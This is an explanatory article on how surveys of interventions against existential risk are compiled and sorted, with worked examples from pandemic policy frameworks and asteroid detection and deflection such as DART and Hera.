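# Surveys of Interventions for Reducing Existential Risks, and How They Are Compiled

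## What a survey of interventions is

A survey of interventions for reducing existential risks is a list of actions that could make human extinction, or a collapse from which humanity never recovers, less likely. The actions range from concrete ones, such as mapping asteroids, to diffuse ones, such as training diplomats. Catalogues of the dangers are older and better known, but many contain little about what anyone could do. The Global Priorities Project, a policy research group in Oxford, wrote a well-documented survey of remedies, *Existential Risk* (2017), with funding from Finland's foreign ministry. The group gathered 107 proposals and recommended three.

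### Existential risks, global catastrophic risks and interventions

The usual definition of an existential risk comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002), which describes it as a risk whose bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Bostrom measured the size of a risk by its scope, meaning how many people are at risk (one person, a local group or everyone), and its intensity, meaning how badly the outcome would hurt them (endurable or terminal). This gives six types of risk, and existential risks are the ones that are both global and terminal. A world war with conventional weapons is not an existential risk, because humanity could eventually recover. Neither is a nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan, which might be terminal for the cities under attack but would not permanently thwart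 humanity's potential.

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. The Global Priorities Project included disasters whose survivors can never rebuild society, and *Extinction of the human species*, a 2025 scholarly review, noted that the category also includes some more esoteric dystopian scenarios.

A global catastrophic risk is a risk of severe harm on a global scale, from which humanity might recover. Some authors use a numerical threshold instead. Baum (2009), reviewing a volume of essays that Bostrom edited with the astronomer Milan Ćirković, reported their threshold as roughly 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in damage. The influenza of 1918–19 far exceeded that threshold, killing over 3% of the world's population, and humanity recovered. A threshold with no upper limit also includes existential risks, so the narrower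 definition is more convenient for distinguishing the two.

The boundary between global catastrophes and existential ones matters less for a list of interventions. The Global Priorities Project gave three reasons why a catastrophe short of extinction could still lead to extinction. Nothing in the last few thousand years has killed more than 20% of the world's population, so nobody knows how civilisation would respond; one disaster could set off others; and a society that is still recovering might be less able to withstand another disaster. The Project stayed neutral on how likely this is, since strong forces may also favour recovery. But if the concern is at all valid, an action that keeps a global catastrophe from getting worse belongs on a list of ways to reduce existential risk.

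An intervention, or option, is an action that someone could take to lower a risk. Goals such as peace and international cooperation, which Bostrom recommended, are therefore not interventions, though a treaty on a named technology would be. Existing programmes count as well as untried ideas, because a funder may do more good by expanding an existing programme than by starting a new one. The long list contains all the options that a compiler has found, before judging any of them. The short list contains those that remain after screening and ranking.

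### Five ways to write about one hazard

Engineered pandemics are a useful example of how a survey of interventions differs from related kinds of documents. These pandemics are outbreaks of a pathogen that someone has altered to make it more dangerous.

A list of hazards helps readers understand how a disaster could happen, but it doesn't offer remedies. For example, Bostrom placed a genetically engineered agent fifth in a rough ordering of sudden extinction scenarios, and described an organism that combines long latency with high virulence and mortality. His evidence included an accident in which Australian researchers who were trying to make a contraceptive virus for mice produced a mousepox strain that killed every unvaccinated animal and half of the vaccinated ones.

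A probability estimate states how likely the same hazard is. *The case for reducing existential risks*, from the social-impact careers organisation 80,000 Hours, reproduced the "very rough" figures of the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord: about 1 in 30 for an existential catastrophe through an engineered pandemic within the next hundred years, and about 1 in 1,000,000 for one through an asteroid or comet. The pandemic risk is more than 30,000 times larger on these figures, but that doesn't show that a given sum spent on pandemics would lower total risk by more, because that depends on what the money can buy. 80,000 Hours also warned that such estimates probably run high, since people who study these risks mostly do so because they already think them important.

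A ranking of causes compares whole problems. 80,000 Hours, for example, compared them by their scale, how many people already work on them, and how easy progress is. Such a ranking can help someone choose between pandemics and global poverty, but it is less useful to someone who has already chosen pandemics and wants to know what to do about them.

A single plan answers that last question with one course of action. The Global Priorities Project's recommendation on engineered pandemics is close to such a plan. It calls for the World Health Organization, the World Organisation for Animal Health, Interpol and the members of the Biological Weapons Convention to draw up joint plans for a severe engineered outbreak and test them in exercises. The Project found that most existing plans dealt with natural outbreaks at the national or regional level, and that plans for deliberate attacks tended to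 assume known agents such as plague or smallpox. The recommendation may well be right, but a reader who sees only the plan cannot tell what the Project compared it with.

A survey of interventions makes this comparison. For this hazard, it would compare the joint exercises with other measures the Global Priorities Project considered: liability insurance for risky laboratory work, a prize for cheap equipment to detect viruses, and an agreement among journals to withhold dangerous findings. It would also include Bostrom's earlier suggestions, such as research into vaccines and antiviral drugs, protective gear, stockpiles of antidotes and rehearsals of emergency quarantine.

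### The five steps

Anyone who compiles a survey of interventions fixes its scope, then gathers, sorts, screens and ranks the options. Only some authors describe these steps. The Global Priorities Project described its procedure in an appendix, so readers can follow each step.

The survey covered existential risk and was written for the international community, mainly diplomats and international organisations. The team asked a range of experts for ideas and told them to put creativity before reliability. The ideas came from the team's own brainstorming, a workshop in Oxford in February 2016, and a joint session that June of two university centres for the study of existential risk, one at Oxford and one at Cambridge. The team sorted the ideas as it gathered them, using several classifications, such as the difference between preventing a disaster and recovering from it, to check for large areas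 that nobody had mentioned.

Screening removed proposals that duplicated others, that were too general to imply a clear course of action, that only one particular actor could pursue, or that did not concern the international community. Each member of the team then scored the remaining proposals independently and in random order, on how difficult they would be to carry out, how much value they would create and what resources were already going towards them. The team kept the fifteen with the highest combined scores and added two that had scored just below them, because the list would otherwise have had no proposals from those two's categories. With help from specialists, the team studied the seventeen more closely and narrowed them to six and then to three.

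The options that bear on engineered pandemics fared as follows.

| Option | How far it got | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| International planning and exercises for engineered pandemics | Final three | Little international planning for such outbreaks existed |
| Support for the World Bank's emergency fund for pandemics | Last six | Kept as a side note because of flaws in the proposal |
| Agreement among publishers to respect decisions not to print findings open to misuse | Last six | Export controls might make it unnecessary, and better screening before funding would reduce the need |
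| Compulsory liability cover for research that could create dangerous pathogens | Last seventeen | Plausible, but a matter for the synthetic biology community |
| Prize for low-cost virus surveillance, such as a cheap DNA sequencer | Last seventeen | Existing funding left little for extra money to achieve |

Only some of these reasons concern an option's merit. Liability cover was left out because it did not suit the audience, and a national regulator working from the same long list might have ranked it first.

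The choices are harder to see when authors take the steps without saying so. Bostrom settled a question of scope in one sentence when he wrote that a vast literature on reducing the danger of nuclear war already existed and that he had nothing to add to it. The American judge Richard Posner made larger cuts in his book *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004). According to *The Big One* (Parson, 2007), Posner divided catastrophes into four categories and kept one risk from each: asteroid impacts, a runaway reaction in a particle accelerator, climate change and bioterrorism. He set aside superintelligent machines, among other things, on the ground that they would need decades of scientific advance to become a real threat. Excluding a hazard in this way also excludes every remedy for it before anyone has examined them.

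### From lists of dangers to lists of remedies

The early overviews gave much less space to remedies than to dangers. Bostrom's 2002 paper has 23 numbered entries for ways humanity's future could go wrong, four of them catch-alls for something unforeseen. The remedies are in a closing section on policy and ethics, mostly as broad directions: more research and public awareness, a framework for international action, a readiness to use force as a last resort, and an effort to speed up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. Bostrom also made a few specific suggestions, such as more money for mapping near-Earth objects and a public watchdog with the authority to commission reviews of hazardous physics experiments before they begin.

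Posner went further and proposed countermeasures for each of his four risks, using cost-benefit analysis as a common method for judging them. Quirk (2006) listed some of the general proposals, including a science court, a centre for catastrophe assessment and response, an international environmental protection agency, a bio-weaponry agency and a catastrophic-risk review for new projects, and called the whole a "scattergun approach". Parson was persuaded that each of the four risks deserved more effort but found the method thin and unevenly applied, so that the conclusions rested on separate arguments for each risk. Both criticisms concern the later steps, because Posner had gathered a fair number of options but the book lacked a consistent way of ordering them.

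Matheny (2007), in *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction*, estimated the cost-effectiveness of one intervention, preventing asteroid impacts large enough to cause extinction. The paper is far from a broad list of interventions, but it showed that a measure against extinction could be evaluated with the same kind of calculation as other public spending. The following year, Ćirković, Sandberg and Matheny used the first test of the Large Hadron Collider as the occasion for an article titled *How can we reduce the risk of human extinction?*

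The imbalance remained a decade later. In *Approaches to the Prevention of Global Catastrophic Risks*, Turchin (2018) remarked that researchers had made large lists of risks but that the list of prevention methods was smaller. He knew of only one comprehensive plan, Elon Musk's combination of safe AI, neural implants, renewable energy and a backup colony on Mars. Turchin thought that ideas for prevention existed but lacked a structure for choosing among them or ordering them, so he offered his own classification. The Global Priorities Project had collected 107 proposals shortly before, but its appendix names only those that survived the first cut, so later compilers could not build on the other ninety or so. 80,000 Hours' *Policy and research ideas to reduce existential risk* (2020) is closer to what Turchin found lacking. It lists remedies by hazard, from engineered pandemics and unaligned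 AI to supervolcanoes and stellar explosions.

### Who uses a survey, and what a gap costs

Different readers want different things from the same list. Funders want to know where an extra grant would change something, which is why the virus-detection prize did poorly. Governments look for actions within their powers; the Finnish ministry paid for a study of what diplomacy could do. Founders of new organisations look for entries that nobody is pursuing, and researchers may care most about those whose value is still unclear. Compilers can serve all of these readers by publishing their long list, which no single short list could do.

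The range of users is one reason to include doubtful options at the gathering stage. Another is that leaving out a good option is a worse mistake than including a weak one. A weak option takes up some of an assessor's time before a later step removes it, but a missing option is never considered, because screening and ranking work only on what is already on the list. Let *p* be the chance that a doubtful candidate turns out to be the best available, *V* the gain from choosing it over the next best, and *c* the value of the time needed to assess it. The candidate is worth including whenever *pV* is greater than *c*, and with existential risks *V* can be very large. 80,000 Hours multiplied a 3% chance of extinction within a century by a population of 10 billion to get 300 million expected deaths. An option that lowered such a risk by one part in a thousand would avert 300,000 of them, which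 would justify assessing a great many poor candidates to find it.

The argument has limits because it assumes that nobody else would have come up with the missing option in time, and that the later steps catch the bad ones. Some entries would do real damage if they slipped through, such as deliberately causing small catastrophes to stop technological progress, which Turchin put in a separate group for "bad plans". Very long lists also leave less time for each item. Still, a wrong judgement about a listed option can be corrected, while nobody can give feedback on a proposal that no one has written down. For example, the Global Priorities Project had marked a large increase in research funding for full development, but dropped it after feedback at a workshop. The project conceded that it had not surveyed the possibilities comprehensively, that another group would very likely have produced a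 different set of ideas, and that excellent interventions might be missing.

Anyone who wants to act on such a survey therefore needs to find out what the options are, how completely the survey lists them, and how much to trust the lists.

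## Ways of sorting interventions: direct and indirect, narrow and broad

Compilers sort interventions partly to find out what is missing, as the Global Priorities Project did, and the gaps they notice depend on the categories they use. Authors use the most common labels, "direct" and "indirect", in at least four senses.

### Four senses of "direct"

A direct intervention, in the simplest sense, has few causal steps between the action and the reduction in risk. Deflecting an asteroid is direct. Astronomers find the object, a spacecraft pushes it, and it misses the Earth. Training diplomats is indirect because the trainees must rise to influential posts, meet a crisis in which their skill matters, and settle a dispute that would otherwise have ended in war.

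In *How to use your career to help reduce existential risk*, 80,000 Hours applies the word "direct" to problems instead. A severe pandemic is a direct risk because it could end humanity's future by itself, while work on a risk factor counts as indirect. A risk factor is a condition, such as hostility between great powers, that raises existential risk without being a catastrophe itself, although 80,000 Hours also lists nuclear war as one. Taking American missiles off hair-trigger alert is therefore indirect in this sense, even though it would lower the chance of an accidental launch in only a step or two.

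People who work on risks from AI also use "direct work" to mean work on the problem itself. They contrast it with strategy work, which tries to find out what would help, and with gathering money, skills and supporters. Technical research on safe AI is direct work in this sense, but there may be many causal steps between the research and a reduction in risk. The research has to succeed, developers have to adopt the results, and the results have to keep working on later systems.

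Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, classify the effects of a project, rather than the whole project, as direct or diffuse. Their questionnaire for AI researchers has a question on each. Direct effects act on a particular hazard, vulnerability or way of failing, while diffuse effects act on contributing factors such as attitudes to safety or the cost of adding safety features. One project can have both, as in their example of a method for detecting unusual behaviour in AI systems. Its direct effect is to help operators notice malicious use, and its diffuse effect is to improve audits and incident reports.

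Hendrycks and Mazeika included diffuse effects because they think failures in complex systems rarely have a single root cause. If every researcher had to show a direct link to a disaster, the analysis would leave out feedback loops and remote causes. That is a good reason to record diffuse effects, but it doesn't show that they are large, and claims to have improved a field's safety culture are hard to check.

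A compiler who mixes up these senses can miss a gap in the list. For example, one who counts technical AI research as direct may conclude that the list has plenty of direct options, when all of them need many further steps before they lower any risk. The simplest solution is to use "direct" and "indirect" only for the number of steps between an intervention and a reduction in risk.

### Steps and paths

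The philosopher Nick Beckstead distinguished broad from targeted, or narrow, attempts to shape the long-term future in his doctoral thesis, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future* (2013). Broad attempts rely on unforeseeable benefits from an action's later consequences, while narrow ones aim at something more specific. The EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, has a reference page called *Broad vs. narrow interventions* that separates the number of causal steps from the number of causal paths, which Beckstead's distinction can conflate.

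A narrow intervention works through few separate paths, while a broad one works through many. Handing out bed nets saves lives in one way, by keeping mosquitoes off people, and takes three steps (distribution, installation and protection). Promoting peace could lower existential risk in many ways, each through a long sequence of events.

The number of steps and the number of paths can vary independently, even though they rise together in those two examples. A food stockpile is direct and broad, because survivors can eat the food whether asteroid dust, volcanic ash or soot from burning cities has ruined the harvest. Lobbying for a telescope to search for asteroids is indirect and narrow. It helps against one hazard in one way, and only if legislators fund the telescope, engineers build it, astronomers spot a dangerous object and a space agency deflects it.

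An intervention is less likely to succeed if its path to success has more steps, but more likely to succeed if it has more paths. If each step has an 80% chance of working, independently of the others, a two-step path succeeds 64% of the time and a five-step path only 33%. But an intervention with three separate five-step paths has a 70% chance that at least one works, which is better than the single two-step path if each path would do the same amount of good. Real paths are seldom independent, since one war could block all three, so the true figure would be lower. Still, long paths alone aren't enough reason to dismiss an intervention that has several of them.

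### The argument from history

*How to compare broad and targeted attempts to shape the far future* (Beckstead, 2013) asks whether it is better to work on specific challenges or to strengthen humanity's capacity to deal with many possible ones. The EA Forum quotes three writers who used history to argue for the second, broad approach, and notes that the philosopher J. J. C. Smart made the same point decades earlier.

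Beckstead imagined someone in 1500 who reads about a telephone in a novel and wants people in the future to communicate over long distances as well as possible. This reader would achieve little by drafting telephone designs, and more by becoming a teacher or resisting threats to scientific progress. The essayist Brian Tomasik described an altruist in 1800 who knew no modern economics, game theory or biology. The altruist would almost certainly have picked the wrong specific issue, but might have guessed correctly that peace and good institutions would matter. Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, described an Englishman in 1500 who tries to prevent the destruction of humanity by spending his life studying the Devil. He would have done more good through ordinary work, investment or science, by adding to the growth that later paid for vaccines and space programmes.

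The argument runs as follows:

1. People in 1500 or 1800 could not have identified the specific problems that would matter centuries later.
2. Narrow work on their best guesses would therefore have been mostly wasted.
3. The broad work open to them, such as teaching, science and peacemaking, did help with problems they had not foreseen.
4. People today are not much better at foreseeing the specific problems of the future.
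5. So broad work is probably the better choice today as well.

Premise 1 is hard to dispute. Tarsney makes a similar point in *Can we predictably improve the far future?* by asking what an educated person of the sixteenth century would have predicted about 2019. Premise 3 is weaker than it looks. The growth that paid for vaccines and rockets also paid for nuclear warheads, so it isn't clear that a little more growth in 1500 would have lowered existential risk. Peace and good institutions are less open to this objection.

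According to the EA Forum, Toby Ord replied that comparisons with earlier centuries may mislead. Most of today's existential risk comes from technologies developed since about the middle of the twentieth century. The Englishman of 1500 had no such technology to make safer, whereas someone today can work on specific dangers that already exist. This is a good answer to premise 4 for hazards that people can already describe, but not for hazards that nobody has identified. Tomasik's doubts were about guesses "more than a few decades out", so they apply to a project designed for the problems of the year 2200 but not to one against a known class of pathogens.

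Ord's other reply concerned neglectedness, meaning how little other people are already doing. Broad interventions receive tens of thousands of times more funding than narrow ones, so he thought people could disagree a good deal about the merits of each and still favour narrow work. Suppose the benefit of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to the amount already spent. If broad work has 10,000 times the funding, it would have to be 10,000 times as valuable at equal funding for the next dollar to do as much good there. This applies to broad work on average, so it doesn't count against a particular broad option that receives little funding. Ord's reply also leaves open which kind would be better at equal funding.

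80,000 Hours also guesses that work on risk factors generally reduces existential risk less than work on direct risks, partly because risk factors attract more attention, but says this is far from a firm rule. *Extinction of the human species* supports work on risk factors. A civilisation that deals well with nuclear war, pandemics and environmental damage would have more resources, better coordination and more foresight when it faced a threat of extinction. These advantages matter most if the greatest risks still lie ahead. A compiler therefore has no good reason to leave out broad options as a group, but should record how much money each one already receives.

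### Prevention, response and resilience

Options can also be sorted by the stage of a disaster at which they act. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (2020), describe three layers of defence. Prevention stops a catastrophe from starting, response stops it from becoming global, and resilience keeps survivors alive and able to recover. Humanity dies out only if all three fail, so the probability of extinction from a given risk is

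*p* = *c* × *g* × *e*

where *c* is the probability that the risk causes a catastrophe, *g* is the probability that the catastrophe becomes global once it has started, and *e* is the probability that a global catastrophe leads to extinction.

Suppose a risk has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe (*c*), which has a 20% chance of becoming global (*g*) and then a 5% chance of killing everyone or preventing recovery (*e*). The total risk is 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.001, or one in a thousand. Halving any one of the three factors halves the total to 0.0005, but subtracting 0.02 lowers it to 0.0008 if taken from *c*, 0.0009 if taken from *g*, and 0.0006 if taken from *e*. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore advise planners to ask which factor they can halve the most times for a given amount of money.

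The best layer to fund depends on the hazard. A large asteroid does global damage as soon as it hits, so *g* is close to 1 and very hard to reduce, and money is better spent on deflection and on food supplies for survivors. Where all three layers have a fair chance of working, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues recommend spending on each, because the cheapest improvements in any one layer run out. This advice applies to large budgets. A small funder may run out of money before it has used up the cheap improvements in the best layer, and would then do better to spend everything there.

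The rule of thumb assumes that an action changes one factor without affecting the others. The EA Forum's *Defense in depth* states this condition as threats combining by multiplication. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues acknowledge that they did not model interactions between layers, and give the example of travel restrictions during a pandemic, which could slow research on a treatment. If the restrictions halve *g* to 0.1 but the delay raises *e* from 0.05 to 0.08, the total falls only to 0.0008. If *e* doubled to 0.1, the gain would disappear. An action can also reduce two factors at once, and one that halves both *c* and *g* cuts the total to a quarter.

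Prevention can change *g* even when it has no effect on anyone's response. For example, a laboratory rule might stop half of all outbreaks, but only ones that would have died out locally. This halves *c* to 0.05. Dangerous outbreaks are then a larger share of those that remain, so *g* rises to 0.4 and the total is still 0.001. The formula remains correct in all these cases, but an assessor has to multiply the changes in every factor, not just the one for the action's own layer.

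The scheme also helps to separate different risks that share a name, such as nuclear war. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues classify each risk by how it starts, how it grows and how it could kill everyone or prevent recovery. In one of their examples, a false alarm sets off a nuclear war, followed by a nuclear winter in which soot blocks sunlight and ruins harvests. In another, a conventional war between proxies escalates to nuclear weapons and civilisation never recovers. Better warning systems and food reserves would help in the first case, but diplomacy and ways to preserve technical skills would matter more in the second.

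Risk factors can weaken several layers at once. A regional war that never becomes a global catastrophe can still hinder the cooperation that prevention and response depend on. A global catastrophe can have the same effect if another follows soon after. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues offer the deadliest accident in aviation history as a small-scale parallel. A terrorist attack at one airport diverted planes to another, which became too congested to use its usual separate routes for taxiing and take-off, and two planes collided on the runway.

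### Turchin's map of plans

Turchin arranged his classification as a grid, with plans down the side and stages across the top. Plan A is to prevent a catastrophe. Plan B is to survive one, through greater resilience, space colonies or refuges. Plan C is to leave records, perhaps on the Moon, that a later civilisation could use to revive humans. Plan D covers improbable ideas, such as asking aliens for help. The stages are research, preparation, measures that use present technology, and measures that use future technology. Turchin wanted people to prepare all the plans at the same time but turn to Plan B only if Plan A fails. He evaluated around 100 ideas for the grid, and 21 entries came from appeals on online forums.

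A compiler can look along a row of the grid for empty cells. In the simplified version of the map, the row for a world government has two entries under implementation (a war of unification and a global surveillance system) and none under research or preparation. An empty cell may mean that nobody has yet thought of an intervention to put there, or that the row does not deserve the effort. Turchin considered a totalitarian world government undesirable and listed it only for completeness.

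Turchin's grid divides the options differently from the three layers of defence. Plan C doesn't fit any of those layers, because it begins after everyone is dead. The grid also has no separate plan for response. Turchin mentions attempts to limit a catastrophe or slow its spread as intermediate steps, and he puts quarantine under Plan A, although it acts on an outbreak that has already begun. A compiler who used only this grid might not notice a shortage of response options.

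Turchin's "bad plans" are those he expects to cause a catastrophe instead of preventing one. They include depopulation, rejecting modern technology and ending research on existential risks. Listing them is useful because anyone who later has the same idea can find the objection to it. But this group is defined by expected harm, while the others are defined by how a plan works, so a plan can fit both. For example, Turchin puts totalitarian world government under Plan A but says it may belong with the bad plans, depending on how it comes about. It would be clearer to sort every plan by how it works and note the expected harm beside it.

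He guessed that if catastrophe were otherwise certain, some version of Plan A would have a 10% chance of preventing it, Plan B a 1% chance, and Plan C less than 0.01%. He gave no calculation for these figures, so they are weak evidence for ranking prevention above survival.

### Vulnerabilities and exposures

Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024) argue in *Governing Boring Apocalypses* that people who study hazards one at a time tend to look for remedies that act on the hazard. They describe risk as the product of hazard, vulnerability and exposure. A hazard is an external source of danger, a vulnerability is a weakness in human systems, and exposure is the point where the two meet. An earthquake is a hazard, a building that would collapse in one is vulnerable, and the building is exposed if it stands in an earthquake zone. Hendrycks and Mazeika use the same formula and point out that its multiplication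 signs only indicate that the factors interact. The halving rule for the three layers of defence therefore doesn't apply to this formula.

Liu and colleagues divide vulnerabilities and exposures into four kinds each, according to how far people are responsible for them.

| Origin | Vulnerability | Exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Comes with human existence | Constant need for food, water and air | Living where supervolcanoes erupt and objects arrive from space |
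| Inaction, or an indirect result of other aims | No programme to defend against asteroids | Unsustainable fishing and hunting |
| Careless action, or a direct result of other aims | Uniform staple crops | Urbanisation and deforestation |
| Deliberate choice | Missiles ready to launch on warning of an attack | Nuclear weapons kept for deterrence |

They also separate built, institutional and cultural vulnerabilities. This suggests some options that a list of hazards could easily miss, such as growing more varied crops, decentralising electricity grids, or persuading intelligence services to disclose the software flaws they keep secret for later use.

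The deliberate cases need a different kind of remedy. A state that keeps its missiles ready to launch on warning accepts some danger of accident in return for stronger deterrence, so better engineering won't remove the danger unless the state also changes its policy. People also accept exposure for their own reasons. After Hurricane Katrina, the United States government spent billions rebuilding New Orleans, although the city remained unsafe even with improved defences.

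Liu and colleagues warn that success against one spectacular hazard may bring only "symbolic" safety if the weaknesses behind other disasters remain. They admit that their approach adds complexity and that fixing one vulnerability could create another. The approach is also broad enough to include economic inequality and urbanisation among the factors that increase exposure, so a compiler still needs a way to judge which of these factors matter for existential risk.

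### A refuge in every scheme

A refuge is a shelter whose occupants could survive a global catastrophe and help rebuild afterwards. Refuges are hard to classify, and each sorting scheme draws attention to a different possible gap in a list of refuges.

| Scheme | Where a refuge falls | Possible gap in the list |
|---|---|---|
| Causal steps | Few steps to survival, many to recovery | Help for survivors after they leave |
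| Causal paths | Narrow in its mechanism, possibly broad in the hazards it covers | Protection where isolation is no use |
| Direct risks and risk factors (80,000 Hours) | Work on a risk factor, poor preparation for catastrophe | Other kinds of preparation |
| Direct work and strategy work | Construction is direct work | Research on which refuges are worth building |
| Direct and diffuse effects (Hendrycks and Mazeika) | Directly reduces vulnerability | Side effects, such as leaders who take more risks because they have a shelter |
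| Layers of defence (Cotton-Barratt and colleagues) | Resilience, so it mainly lowers *e* | Prevention and response for the same hazard |
| Plans and stages (Turchin) | Plan B | Research and fundraising, since his row lists only types of refuge |
| Vulnerability and exposure (Liu and colleagues) | Its absence is an institutional vulnerability caused by inaction | Someone to pay for it |

Even a single source can be unclear about whether a refuge is a narrow or broad intervention. Turchin lists survival bunkers among general measures against a wide range of risks, but later says that temporary shelters on Earth would help against only a small range, such as medium-sized asteroid impacts and some biological risks. The smaller range looks more plausible. *No Place to Hide?*, a review of how different locations would fare in nuclear war, pandemics, volcanic eruptions and other disasters, found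 no place on Earth that is resilient to all of them. Australia did well in the widest range of scenarios, but even Australia would need continued trade and international cooperation, which an isolated shelter would lack.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues argue that a self-sufficient shelter could protect people from a disease spread by its carriers, and feed them if the climate no longer supported farming. It would be little use against a hazard that reaches the whole planet at once, such as a deadly gamma-ray burst, though they suggest that settlements on other planets may eventually help with these. They also cite Beckstead's argument that new shelters would add little, because isolated peoples, submarine crews and existing shelters already offer some of the same protection. If he is right, these groups already lower *e*, and the benefit of a new refuge is only the further reduction it provides.

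Liu and colleagues treat both the lack of refuges and the lack of research on foods that people could produce during a volcanic winter as failures of public investment. A compiler who took this view would add proposals for a public fund, or for a body with a duty to keep refuges stocked and staffed. Turchin's row for refuges includes neither proposal, though it ranges from bunkers and submarines to shelters built with nanotechnology.

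## Options against asteroid impacts

There are few options against asteroids, because an impact happens only if an asteroid and the Earth reach the same point at the same moment. People can find the asteroid in advance, change its speed so that it arrives early or late, break it up, or move out of its way. Engineers can estimate how well each option should work, and they have tried one on a real asteroid.

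An asteroid 140 metres across could devastate a region. One larger than 1 km could throw up enough dust to dim sunlight and ruin harvests around the world. The asteroid that struck 66 million years ago, at the end of the age of the dinosaurs, was about 10 km across. Much of the current work on asteroids therefore concerns disasters far short of extinction.

| Option | Warning needed | Size it suits |
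|---|---|---|
| Gravity tractor | Decades | Up to about 200 m |
| Kinetic impactor | Several years to decades | Up to several hundred metres |
| Nuclear explosion at a distance | Years | Hundreds of metres to several kilometres |
| Breaking up | Months or more | About 100 m, possibly larger |
| Evacuation | Days to weeks | Up to about 50 m, or more if a whole region can move |

These ranges are approximate, since an asteroid's orbit and composition matter as well as its size.

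### Finding and tracking

Survey telescopes photograph the same areas of sky repeatedly, and software picks out the points of light that have moved. Astronomers calculate an orbit from several sightings and project it forward, often for about a century. The projection shows whether anyone needs to change the asteroid's path, and no other option can begin without it.

The United States Congress became interested in asteroid impacts after fragments of a comet hit Jupiter in 1994, some leaving scars larger than the Earth. In 1998 it ordered NASA to search for asteroids larger than 1 km, of which astronomers then knew about 200, or some 20%, according to Astronomy (2025). By August 2025 they had found 874, about 95% of the estimated total, with about 50 left to find, according to NASA's *Near-Earth Asteroids as of August 2025* (2025). They had found 11,373 asteroids larger than 140 metres, or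 about 45%, with about 14,000 left to find. NASA's planetary defence officer, Kelly Fast, put this share at about 40% in February 2026 (The Washington Times, 2026). Both shares depend on an estimate of the total, but either is far below the target Congress set in 2005, which was 90% by 2020 according to the NASA Office of Inspector General.

The search for the largest asteroids has already greatly lowered the estimated risk. Asteroids larger than 1 km are commonly estimated to hit the Earth about once every 500,000 years, a chance of 1 in 5,000 per century. About 95% of them have been found, and none of those is on course to hit in the next hundred years. If the other 5% are as likely to hit as the known ones were thought to be before they were tracked, the remaining chance over that period is about 1 in 100,000. Comets are a separate problem because they move faster and often arrive from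 the outer solar system with little warning.

Two new telescopes should find many of the smaller objects. The Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile began a ten-year survey of the southern sky on 29 June 2026. It takes an image about every 40 seconds and will return to each point about 800 times, according to UW News' *Rubin Observatory begins landmark 10-year timelapse of night sky* (2026). In six weeks of earlier trials it found more than 11,000 new asteroids, though only 33 were near-Earth objects. According to the Planetary Society's *The Vera C. Rubin Observatory*, the survey is expected to raise the share of near-Earth objects larger than 140 metres that are known from about 40% to 70%.

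Rubin detects reflected sunlight, so it has trouble with dark asteroids and cannot look close to the Sun. NASA's NEO Surveyor, a space telescope, will detect asteroids' heat instead. It is due to launch in September 2027 and observe for at least five years from a point 1.5 million km from the Earth in the direction of the Sun, according to Universe Today's *The Asteroid Hunter*. The spacecraft was still on the ground in October 2026 (NASA, 2026).

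### How much push an asteroid needs

A small change in an asteroid's speed also changes the length of its orbit, so the asteroid runs further ahead or behind on every lap. Over several orbits, the shift in its position is roughly

shift = 3 × change in speed × time

Moving an asteroid by one Earth radius, about 6,400 km, requires changing its velocity by about 7 mm per second if the push comes ten years before the impact, and by half that if it comes twenty years before. Discovering an asteroid early therefore helps as much as having a more powerful spacecraft.

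A kinetic impactor is a spacecraft that rams the asteroid. NASA tested the method with DART, the Double Asteroid Redirection Test, which hit Dimorphos, an asteroid 151 metres wide, on 26 September 2022. The result was much easier to measure because Dimorphos orbits a larger asteroid, Didymos. A change in speed of a few millimetres per second is tiny compared with an asteroid's speed around the Sun, but Dimorphos moves around Didymos at only about 17 cm per second, and astronomers can time its orbit from Earth as the pair dims and brightens.

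The DART spacecraft had a mass of 580 kg and struck at 6.1 km per second, according to TecnoAndroid's *Sonda Hera vola a rettangoli attorno agli asteroidi di DART*. The collision shortened the target asteroid's orbital period of 11 hours and 55 minutes by 33 minutes, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *ESA's Hera spacecraft captures images of asteroid impact crater* (2026). NASA had set 73 seconds as the minimum for success. The period fell by 4.6%, and for a nearly circular orbit the speed changes by a third of that, about 1.5%, or roughly 2.7 mm per second. The same push on a lone asteroid with the target's mass would take about 25 years to shift it by one Earth radius.

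Much of the push on Dimorphos came from debris that DART's impact threw off the surface, which drove the asteroid in the opposite direction. The DART team estimated that Dimorphos gained between 2.2 and 4.9 times the spacecraft's momentum. The range is wide because nobody had measured the asteroid's mass. Planners need to know this multiplier to work out how large a spacecraft they would need for the next target.

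The European Space Agency sent Hera to study the effects of DART's impact on the asteroid Dimorphos, and the team presented its first results on 25 November 2026. The impact flattened one face of Dimorphos into a crater as wide as the asteroid and left the asteroid tumbling, while the boulder fields elsewhere looked unchanged, according to IT-Online's *Hera reveals stadium-sized crater from controlled asteroid impact* (2026). Hundreds of boulders a few metres across now circle Dimorphos and Didymos, the larger asteroid it orbits. Hera was due to move from 25–30 km away to about 13 km in December and to release two small satellites in January 2027, one with a radar to study an asteroid's interior. Until the team has measured Dimorphos's mass, DART is good evidence that an impactor can move an asteroid of this size, but weaker evidence of how far it would move a different one.

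A gravity tractor is slower than an impactor but more predictable, because its effect doesn't depend on the strength of the asteroid's surface, which is the main uncertainty about impactors. A heavy spacecraft hovers beside the asteroid, angling its thrusters so that the exhaust misses the surface, and their mutual gravity pulls the asteroid along. The astronauts Edward Lu and Stanley Love, who proposed the idea in 2005, calculated that a 20-tonne craft could deflect an asteroid 200 metres wide with about 20 years' warning. Hovering 150 metres from the asteroid's centre, the craft would change the asteroid's speed by about 2 mm per second each year. Nobody has flown a gravity tractor, and its pull would be far too weak for an asteroid 1 km wide, because the spacecraft would have to hover much further from the centre.

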